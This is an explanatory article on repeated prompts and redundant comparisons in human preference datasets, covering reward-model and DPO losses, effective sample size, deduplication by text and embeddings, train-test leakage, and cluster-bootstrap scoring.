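# Repeated Prompts and Redundant Comparisons in Human Preference Datasets

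## How preference datasets are made and what counts as repetition

Each entry in a human preference dataset holds a prompt (the text a language model has to respond to, including any earlier conversation), two responses to it, and one person's judgment of which response is better. That judgment is called a comparison, and the person who makes it is called a rater. Developers train chatbots on such data because nobody has managed to define in code what makes an answer helpful or clear, but people can recognise the better of two answers. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the method, that people find this far easier than writing a good answer.

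Preference datasets contain several kinds of repetition. The same prompt appears more than once, one prompt has several pairs of responses, several people judge the same pair, and occasionally a faulty export writes a row twice. The builder paid for some of this repetition on purpose, and the rest is waste. Anyone who builds or audits a dataset has to tell the two apart before deciding what to delete and what to buy next.

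### Collecting comparisons

Collection begins with prompts, some from people using a live product and others from paid writers. One or more language models write the responses, and a rater reads them side by side and picks a favourite. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response, so the dataset stores the prompt with that response as chosen and the other as rejected.

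The details of this procedure vary. Many raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though developers usually discard the strength before training and keep only the winner. Some tasks take seconds and others take much longer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters compared long AI-written research reports. The guidelines asked for ten to fifteen minutes per pair and allowed no ties. At least three raters judged every pair, so each majority verdict took at least half an hour of combined rater time. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with the data arriving in weekly batches.

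At such prices, dataset builders must decide how much rater overlap (how many raters judge the same pair) to pay for, and their choices vary widely. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with four raters per pair, another with three to five, and a third in which most comparisons have a single rater. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, 25 people judged each of ten response pairs for each of 50 prompts, giving 12,500 comparisons of only 500 distinct pairs. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) mixes levels of overlap. It has 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries, and at least ten raters judged each of 2,582 sets consisting of a prompt and its responses.

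Repetition also comes from the format of the task. When a rater picks a favourite from four responses, that choice yields three comparisons, the favourite against each of the others, and all three share a prompt, a rater and a winner. Rankings of four to nine responses, which OpenAI collected for its InstructGPT model, yield even more comparisons. Developers also often split a long conversation into one training example per turn, as Lambert describes. The prompt for the fifth turn then contains the whole prompt for the fourth, so the examples share much of their text even though none is a copy of another.

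### From comparisons to a trained model

The older way to use comparisons goes through a reward model: a language model with an altered last layer, so that it puts out a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Raters never supply scores. Developers infer them from choices, with the help of an assumption named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$:

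$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can identify only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data contain no direct evidence on whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

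To train the reward model, developers compute a loss for every comparison, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

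Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Its loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_c) - \beta \log q(y_r)\big), \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols $x$, $y_c$, $y_r$ and $\sigma$ are defined as above. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, would write response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. Their ratio $q(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. If training has doubled the probability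 of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the two ratios differ by a factor of four, whose logarithm is 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression in the brackets is 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 53%. The loss is therefore still high, and training continues to widen the gap between the two ratios.

DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces the score with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio. In both methods, each row of the dataset enters the average once unless someone sets weights, so a row that appears twice counts double.

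### Five kinds of repetition

A small invented dataset shows the differences. Response A recommends salt, B recommends white vinegar, and C recommends cold water followed by detergent. D and E are answers a model wrote for the prompt in the last row.

| Row | Prompt | Responses | Rater | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | A, B | Ana | A |
| 2 | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | A, B | Ana | A |
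| 3 | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | A, B | Ben | B |
| 4 | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | A, C | Ana | C |
| 5 | What removes a red wine stain from cotton? | D, E | Ben | D |

Row 2 is a copy of row 1 created by an export error, so it adds no information. It still affects training because it gives Ana's choice twice the weight of Ben's. If the error had copied every row, the average loss would have stayed the same and training would only have used more compute.

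A copied row looks just like a repeat judgment, in which the same rater compares the same pair again on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, would match her earlier choice at that rate ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). The figure is rough because there were so few participants, but it is far enough from 100% to show that a second judgment by the same rater is new evidence. An auditor therefore needs a timestamp or an identifier for each judgment before deleting rows that look alike.

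Ben's judgment in row 3 adds information about one pair. If row 1 were the only data, the loss would keep falling however large the gap between the scores of A and B became. With Ben's choice of B included, the best-fitting gap is zero. More raters would make the estimate more precise. With 25 raters from an evenly divided population, the estimated share preferring A would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. But more judgments of salt against vinegar would add little information about other answers, and even less about other questions.

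Row 4 introduces a new response, C, and adds information about the prompt by placing a third answer on the same scale as A and B. It also makes the comparison between C and B partly predictable. If A leads B by one point and C leads A by one point, then C leads B by two, and under the Bradley-Terry model 88% of raters would choose C over B. Collecting that judgment would add a redundant comparison, one whose outcome largely follows from others in the dataset. It would still have some value, because the one-point leads are themselves estimates and a surprising answer would correct them.

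The prompt in row 5 is a near-duplicate of the first, asking the same question in different words, and the responses are new. Ben's choice is about as informative as a comparison of new responses to the original prompt, and it adds a little evidence on whether preferences stay the same when the wording changes. A program that matches prompts letter by letter counts two different prompts in this table, even though both ask the same question about wine stains.

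The last kind of repetition, another training pass, does not change the table. The model goes through all five rows again. Raters have supplied no new judgments, but the model may fit the existing ones more closely, including chance effects of which rater judged which comparison. According to Lambert, most developers train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. Copying a row amounts to giving that example a second pass while the others get only one.

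### Effective sample size

Most collected comparisons add more information than a copied row, which adds none, but less than a comparison on an entirely new prompt, which counts as one full comparison. Effective sample size is the number of independent comparisons that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in the dataset.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Take $m$ comparisons on the same prompt, and record some quantity for each, for example a 1 if the rater chose the longer response and a 0 otherwise. Let each have variance $s^2$, and let any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum has a part $m s^2$ from the comparisons taken singly and a part $m(m-1) r s^2$ from the ways in which they move together. If they were independent there would be only the first part. The correlation has thus multiplied the variance by $1 + (m-1)r$, and $n$ comparisons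 in total are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

The divisor is called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's (1965) work on surveys. The correlation $r$ is the share of the total variation that lies between prompts rather than within them. In the example, $r$ would be high if raters kept choosing the longer answer for some prompts and the shorter one for others.

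A dataset of 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 2,500 prompts has $m = 4$ comparisons per prompt. If $r = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$, so the dataset is equivalent to about 5,260 independent comparisons. This effective number would be 10,000 if $r = 0$ and 2,500, or one per prompt, if $r = 1$. With $r = 0.3$, doubling the comparisons to 20,000 on the same prompts raises it only to about 6,450, and further labelling on those prompts cannot raise it above $2{,}500 / 0.3$, or about 8,330. Spreading the 20,000 comparisons over 5,000 prompts would raise it to about 10,530.

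Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe this problem in a medical trial where four physicians recruited 32 patients each. The correlation among patients of the same physician was only 0.017, yet the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent patients, and the chance of detecting the effect fell from the planned 80% to 61%. To restore the planned 80%, the investigator would have needed almost 320 patients with four physicians, but only 160 with sixteen.

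The size of $r$ in human preference data is much less clear, and the 0.3 above is an illustration. On a related problem, *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when language models mention individual people in their answers and reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With an average of 20 observations per prompt, 2,400 observations carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Those observations are model outputs, not raters' choices, so the figure shows little more than that correlations within a prompt can be far larger than those among a doctor's patients.

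The formula assumes that any two comparisons on the same prompt are equally correlated, which is unlikely in preference data. Ana's and Ben's verdicts on salt against vinegar are probably more correlated with each other than either is with a verdict on two other answers to the same question. This is the easier assumption to relax. Noonan (2026) shows in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that the average correlation over all pairs can replace $r$ in a related problem, estimating a cutoff from grouped data.

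This form of the formula also requires every prompt to have the same number of comparisons. Kish advises using the mean number per prompt, which works when the numbers are similar but understates the design effect when they vary widely. In that case, Noonan uses a classical correction, the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives large groups more influence. Suppose that 2,000 prompts have one comparison each and 500 prompts have sixteen. The dataset still has 10,000 comparisons on 2,500 prompts, with a mean of four. But the corrected value of $m$ is 13, so the design effect rises to 4.6, and the dataset is equivalent to about 2,170 independent comparisons when every row has equal weight.

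A dataset's effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. Noonan found that the same 1,000 rows from a collection of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For preference data, this means that $r$ can be given a value only after specifying what the comparisons are meant to measure. Raters' taste for longer responses may cluster heavily by prompt, while their dislike of factual errors hardly clusters. The formula also describes the precision of an average. A reward model has many parameters and learns from the text of the responses as well as raters' choices, so 5,260 is a guide to how much repetition reduces precision, but it does not predict the model's accuracy.

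All of this also depends on counting $m$ correctly. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models on their own prompts. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, over 99.9% of the prompts had a single judgment for a given pair, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the error estimates practically unchanged. This shows that repetition can be ignored when ranking two models against each other, but not that it can be ignored when training a reward model on the pooled data, because Lee identified prompts by the website's question number and counted them separately for each pair of models. Two visitors who typed the same question, in the same words or different ones, would have received different numbers.

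## Finding repeated prompts and keeping them out of the test set

An identifier can't show that two people asked the same question, so an auditor has to compare the prompts themselves. This comparison determines which rows to delete and how to split the data into training and test sets. A prompt that appears in both sets causes leakage, an overlap that can distort test scores.

Drawing test rows at random makes leakage almost certain when prompts have several comparisons. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, four on each of 2,500 prompts, and a random tenth of the rows goes into the test set. A test row has no prompt in common with the training set only if the other three rows on its prompt are also in the test set, which happens about one time in a thousand ($0.1^3$). With two comparisons per prompt, 90% of test rows would still share a prompt with a training row.

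### Matching the text

The method that needs the least computation is exact matching after normalising, which means removing differences that rarely affect the meaning, such as capital letters and double spaces. A program computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each normalised prompt and groups prompts with the same fingerprint. This works on millions of rows because the program doesn't have to compare every pair of prompts.

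How far to normalise prompts depends on their subject matter. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on training targets for reward models, standardised Unicode characters, lower-cased the text and collapsed whitespace. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different users' preferences, also deleted every character that wasn't a letter or a digit. That rule makes "What is 8 + 3?" and "What is 8 - 3?" the same prompt, which is a risk because some of the benchmark's prompts are mathematics and programming problems. The first paper's rule can also merge different prompts, to a lesser extent, because its Unicode standardisation (NFKC) turns x² into x2.

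For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for prompts that start with the same long stretch of text. This rule finds conversations that developers have split into one example per turn. It also groups requests that use the same template with a different document pasted in at the end, though these may be quite different tasks. It misses any two prompts that differ in their first word.

OpenAI added two safeguards that don't depend on the prompts' text. It kept at most 200 prompts per user, and it split the data into training, validation and test sets by user. Reworded versions of a request from one user therefore stay in the same set, even if a program wouldn't match them. The same question from two different users can still end up in different sets.

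A common test for overlap with public benchmarks is an n-gram match, which is a run of words that appears in both texts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and removed any pair that shared a 13-word run with a prompt from their evaluation benchmarks. Runs that long rarely recur by chance, but many prompts are shorter. "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" has eleven words, so a strict 13-word rule would miss even an exact copy.

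Shorter runs solve that problem but flag stock phrases. Liu and colleagues repeated their check with runs of 5 to 13 words, searching responses as well as prompts, and had a language model discard hits that were only common phrases. None of the new hits was real contamination. Even in the first round, which used 13-word runs, about 23% of the flagged samples were false positives on manual inspection. A raw count of n-gram matches therefore overstates contamination, and the flagged rows are worth reading before they are deleted.

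MinHash finds texts that overlap heavily without being identical. A program cuts each prompt into overlapping pieces, such as every run of three characters, and treats the prompt as a set of pieces. The measure of overlap between sets $A$ and $B$ is their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared pieces divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

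To estimate $J$ with little computation, the program assigns every piece a pseudo-random number and records the smallest number in each set. Every piece in the union is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sets' minimums match if and only if that piece is in both sets, which happens with probability $J$. Repeating this with 128 different numberings gives 128 minimums per prompt, and the share that match between two prompts estimates $J$ with a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points.

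A million prompts would still form about 500 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, the program divides the minimums into $b$ bands of $r$ values each and examines a pair only if at least one whole band agrees. The probability of that is

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

With eight bands of sixteen values, the program examines 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.95, 46% of those at 0.85 and 0.2% of those at 0.60. The cut-off is therefore gradual, and the program may miss pairs near the chosen threshold.

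CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), uses three-character pieces and a default similarity threshold of 0.85. The two wine questions from the invented dataset, "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and "What removes a red wine stain from cotton?", share 15 of their 64 distinct pieces. That gives a similarity of 0.23, so MinHash would treat them as unrelated. Long prompts can cause the opposite error. Suppose a prompt with 700 distinct pieces asks for a summary in French, and another is identical except for the word "German". At most eight pieces differ on each side, so the similarity is about 0.98 and MinHash would match the prompts, even though a good response to one is useless for the other.

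### Matching the meaning

Detecting a reworded question takes an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Zhou and Li began with 5,551 prompts from seven datasets and dropped 1,276 that assigned the model a role or contained non-English text. Exact matching removed 712 more. They then grouped the remaining prompts by greedy clustering, in which each prompt joins an existing cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's representative and otherwise starts a new one. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70, keeping one prompt per cluster removed another 192 and left 3,371.

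Other projects use much higher thresholds. The example configuration for CuratorKIT uses 0.92, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, counted prompts as near-duplicates only above 0.95. These numbers aren't comparable, because Zhou and Li used a different embedding model from Singh and colleagues, and the same two prompts can get different similarity scores from different models. Zhou and Li also used 0.70 to decide whether a rewording counted as a paraphrase. Using the same threshold for both purposes is consistent, but one loose enough to admit free paraphrases may also merge a question about cotton with one about silk. An auditor can check whether this happens by reading a few dozen pairs just above the threshold and a few dozen just below it.

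The right threshold also depends on the purpose. It makes sense to cluster more loosely for a train-test split than for deleting duplicates. In a split, merging two different prompts by mistake does little harm, because both stay in the dataset and just end up on the same side, whereas a missed duplicate can put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. In deletion, the mistaken merge is the worse error because it throws away data that somebody paid for.

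Prompt A can be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. Greedy clustering may then put B and C in different clusters, depending on the order in which the program reads the prompts. When splitting the data into training and test sets, it is safer to link every pair whose similarity is above the threshold and keep all prompts connected by a chain of links in the same set, so that no close pair is divided between the two sets. This occasionally produces a very large cluster, which an auditor should inspect before assigning it to either set.

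### Prompt alone, or prompt with both responses

All these methods require choosing which text to compare. In the five-row wine dataset, row 1 records Ana's choice of response A over B, row 2 is a faulty copy of row 1, row 3 records Ben's opposite choice, row 4 adds a third response, and row 5 rewords the question and has new responses. The table shows what would happen if a program kept only the first row of each group.

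| Text compared | Groups of rows | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, by meaning | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 together | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Prompt, exact | 1, 2, 3 and 4 together; 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Prompt and both responses, in either order | 1, 2 and 3 together; 4; 5 | 2, 3 |
| Prompt, chosen response, rejected response | 1 and 2 together; 3; 4; 5 | 2 |

Only the last option removes the faulty copy and nothing else. Liu and colleagues used it in the V2 pipeline, where they discarded a pair if its conversation history, chosen response and rejected response all matched those of another pair from any source. CuratorKIT also includes both responses in its hash for preference data. Deleting by prompt alone would have removed Ben's dissent from this dataset, along with all the evidence about the third response.

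Matching on prompt, winner and loser can still delete valid judgments when several people rated the same pair, because raters who agree produce identical rows. If 20 of 25 raters choose A and five choose B, deduplication leaves one row for each verdict, turning an 80% preference into a tie. Matching on the rater's identifier and a timestamp as well prevents this.

The data should be split by prompt alone, and the broadest grouping of prompts is the safest. All five rows should go on the same side of the split, because training a reward model on row 1 exposes it to the question in row 5 and to some of what raters think about answers to that question.

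### How much repetition there is

The organisers of Chatbot Arena deduplicate their data before releasing it, so no one can tell from the public files how often visitors repeat each other's prompts. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, instead used the prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. The table compares their figures with those from the two studies that pooled existing datasets.

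| Source | Data | What counts as repeated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 197,217 single-turn Arena prompts | Prompts lost to deduplication, monthly average | 20.14% |
| Singh and colleagues | Arena prompts from December 2024 | Same text again in January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Arena prompts from December 2024 | Cosine above 0.95 with a January prompt | 9% |
| Zhou and Li | 4,275 prompts from seven datasets, after the first filter | Exact match after normalising | 16.7% |
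| Zhou and Li | The same 4,275 prompts | Further matches at a cosine of 0.70 | 4.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | 24,806 held-out pairs | Prompt also in another part of the data | 9.1% |

The Arena rate peaked at 26.5% in March 2025, when Cohere was testing several unreleased models on the site. Some of the repetition may come from contests between two Cohere models, which would have sent Cohere the same prompt twice. Visitors may also resend a favourite question to see how other models handle it. Either explanation would mean more repetition within a month than between months, which fits the figures. The 7.3% that reappeared a month later is better evidence that people keep asking the same things.

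Exact matching found about 80% of the detected repeats in both Zhou and Li's pool and the December-to-January comparison, although the embedding thresholds were very different. A builder with little time can catch most of these repeats with a normalising rule and a hash. Rewordings that fell below the thresholds weren't counted, so the true share of reworded questions may be higher.

Prompts repeat in Lin and colleagues' data for another reason. They pooled several public datasets, including two versions of UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with AI-rated responses. These two versions supplied 22,142 of the 24,806 held-out pairs, which probably explains much of why the pairs covered only 14,662 distinct prompts. The same prompt can therefore enter a pooled dataset under two source names, and checking each source separately would not find the repeat.

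Lin and colleagues removed every held-out pair whose prompt also occurred in their training, validation or test data. They removed 2,245 pairs and 2,108 prompts, leaving 22,561 pairs on 12,554 prompts. Of the removed pairs, 121 shared a prompt with the training data, 904 with the validation set and 1,252 with the existing test set, including a few that overlapped with more than one. Only the 121 are leakage in the strict sense, but the others matter because researchers use validation and test results to choose between methods, which makes a final test on the same prompts less independent.

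### What leakage does to scores

Singh and colleagues estimated how much a developer could gain from Arena data. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations and the rest from Cohere's own mixture. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

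| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena.

Repeated prompts can explain only part of that gain, and the size of that part is unknown. The description of the experiment mentions no check for ArenaHard prompts in the training data, so some test prompts may have been there. But Arena conversations also taught the model which topics Arena users bring up and what kind of response they expect, which would help on new prompts from the same site. The flat MMLU scores don't show how much each effect contributed, because a model can learn to write much better chat responses without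 getting better at multiple-choice questions. A fourth model, trained on Arena data without the ArenaHard prompts and their near-duplicates, would have separated the two effects.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of repeated prompts in *Skywork-Reward*, the predecessor of the V2 project, and their scores moved in the opposite direction. They trained reward models on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test set.

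The overlap with the test set seems to have been unintentional. Most of the suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of prompts written by the largest Llama 3.1 model. The maintainers suspected that this model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. RewardBench had also taken some of its prompts from sources that draw on popular training datasets. A builder who buys or generates synthetic prompts can therefore include test data unintentionally.

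The maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, flagged 5,402 training prompts. Removing the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra reduced that number to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell much less, from 673 to 460, because a few remaining training prompts can match many test prompts. An audit should report both counts, since the first alone makes the cleaning look more thorough than it was.

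Retraining on the cleaned data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Both models improved on safety and reasoning, but the smaller one lost 1.1 points on ordinary chat and the larger one lost 1.5 on the harder chat questions. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggested that many of the deleted pairs contained preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but left a closer examination to future work.

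These gains are too small to show that leakage lowers scores. With about 3,000 test items and an accuracy near 93%, sampling error alone is about half a point. Retraining adds variation too. When Lin and colleagues trained the same ordinary reward model three times, changing only the random seed, its accuracy on their own test ranged from 74.3% to 74.9%. Liu and colleagues also used a small validation set to stop the new runs early, a step they don't mention when describing the original training. The safest reading is that the overlap gave their models no noticeable advantage.

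The difference between the two tasks plausibly explains why one result was a gain of 26 points and the other a change of half a point. The Cohere model had to write a response, and if a test prompt was in its training data, it had also trained on a response that it could imitate. A reward model on RewardBench has to choose between two given responses. A training pair with the same prompt but other responses doesn't show which of those two is right, and its label may even favor the kind of response that the benchmark counts as wrong. In Magpie Ultra, another reward model had picked the winners, and its choices needn't match those of the people who built the benchmark.

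The two experiments also changed very different amounts of data, with Singh and colleagues replacing up to 70% of the training mixture and Liu and colleagues removing about 6%. Neither study tested the effect of training a reward model on the test comparisons themselves, including both responses and the verdict. That would be far more likely to inflate a score than a shared prompt is.

An auditor can't correct a score for leakage by subtracting a typical amount, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. The auditor can instead report accuracy separately for test prompts that have a match in the training data and those that don't. Accuracy on the unmatched prompts is the figure to use when comparing models on new questions. A gap between the two figures may reflect leakage, but it may also mean that common questions are easier.

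### Splitting and scoring by prompt

Treating the prompt cluster as the unit at every step avoids most of these problems. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 comparisons with 1,250 different prompt identifiers.

1. **Cluster the prompts.** Pool all sources first. Exact matching after light normalising reduces the 1,250 identifiers to 1,100 prompts, and linking prompts with similar embeddings reduces these to 1,000 clusters.
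2. **Split by cluster.** Draw 100 clusters at random for the test set and move all their comparisons with them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of the 100 have exactly four comparisons, so the test set has 400 rows.
3. **Look for leaks.** Find the closest training prompt for every test prompt and read the most similar pairs. Search the training data for prompts from any public benchmark that will appear in the results.
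4. **Score the model and resample the clusters.** The accuracy comes from the 400 rows, but the confidence interval comes from the 100 clusters.

Say the reward model agrees with the rater on 280 of the 400 comparisons, an accuracy of 70%, distributed like this:

| Correct out of four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

If the 400 rows were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 400}$, or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 65.5% to 74.5%. But the model tends to get a cluster mostly right or mostly wrong. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. It draws 100 clusters with replacement from the 100 in the test set, including all four rows of a cluster each time it is drawn, and computes the accuracy on the resulting rows. It repeats this several thousand times and uses the range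 of the middle 95% of the accuracies as the confidence interval.

The result is predictable here because all clusters are the same size. The accuracies of the 100 clusters have a standard deviation of 0.312, so the standard error of their average is $0.312 / \sqrt{100}$, or 3.1 points. The interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The 400 rows carry about as much information as 215 independent ones, which matches the effective sample size formula with a within-prompt correlation of 0.29. A builder who releases a reward model only if its accuracy is clearly above 65% would approve this one based on the first interval and hold it back based on the second.

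When comparing two models, researchers must also score both on the same resampled clusters, and the interval should describe the difference between their scores, because a draw with many hard prompts lowers both. Lin and colleagues did this with 50,000 draws, using normalised prompts as clusters. In every draw they also resampled their three training runs, so that the interval reflects some of the variation between seeds. They acknowledge that three runs provide limited evidence of that variation.

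When clusters differ in size, the builder also has to choose how to average accuracy. Counting every comparison equally gives the accuracy on a typical comparison, while averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives the accuracy on a typical prompt. For the models that Lin and colleagues trained with ordinary 0-or-1 targets, the first figure was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher in every run because the models did better on prompts with more comparisons. Lin and colleagues treated two models as equally accurate if the interval for the difference stayed within one point, so the choice of average can matter as much as the effects under study. The builder should make this choice before anyone sees the scores.

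The split also has to be maintained as new data arrives. If data arrives every week, each new prompt should be compared with the existing clusters and put in the same set, training or test, as the cluster it matches. CuratorKIT saves its index of embeddings between runs, which makes this check practical, although it is designed to reject repeats. Using the latest month as the test set does not replace the check, because prompts can reappear a month later, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

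A test set without repeated prompts has a drawback because it measures performance only on new questions, while real users also ask old ones. A builder who wants to predict performance in live use can score new and repeated prompts separately, then weight each score by that group's share of traffic. If the model agrees with raters on 70% of comparisons for new prompts and 80% for repeated ones, and a tenth of live prompts are repeats, the expected agreement rate is 71%.

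## Whether to remove duplicates: what pretraining and fine-tuning experiments show

Much of the evidence on which repeats to delete from a preference dataset comes from other kinds of training. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, experiments mostly found that duplicates are harmful. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, repetition has sometimes helped a great deal. Preference data share some features with the data used in each.

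### The original case for deletion

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4, a second on a version without near-duplicate documents, and a third on a version without repeated runs of 50 tokens. After one pass through the data, the models generated text without a prompt. Passages copied from the training data made up 1.93% of the first model's tokens, 0.19% of the second's and 0.14% of the third's. Removing duplicates didn't worsen overall perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text.

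Carlini and colleagues found a smaller benefit in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Their models had memorized 1.2% of sequences with deduplication and 3.6% without it. Deduplication didn't help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, perhaps because cleaning programs miss some variants of such common text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on a whole dataset for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on new text.

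### How many copies do the most harm

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that repeating a small part of the training data can do more harm at an intermediate number of copies than at a lower or higher one. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing power this wastes by training models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. Only the size of the pool, and therefore the number of repeats, varied. For example, the 10% could be 1% of the training text repeated ten times or 0.01% repeated a thousand times.

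Held-out loss, the error in predicting text outside the training data, was again highest at an intermediate number of repeats. The table shows the worst case for the smallest and largest models when trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Worst number of repeats | Distinct tokens in the pool | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | About 1,400 | About 50,000 | 19% |
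| 344 million parameters | About 155 | About 4.5 million | 33% |

The last column comes from a curve fitted to six runs without repetition. The largest model's worst run reached a loss that a run without repeats would have reached with 67% of the compute, or 33% less. Across the whole experiment, the highest loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of the matching run without repeats, but loss falls so slowly with compute that offsetting a small increase takes much more compute. The 33% is a rough figure because the curve was fitted to so few runs and there was only one run per setting. The finding that loss peaks at an intermediate number of repeats is better supported, since it appeared at every model size.

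Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this peak in a linear regression that uses only some of the variables that affect the outcome. The missing variables act as noise. This noise tends to average out across independent examples, but not across copies of the same example, because every copy carries the same noise.

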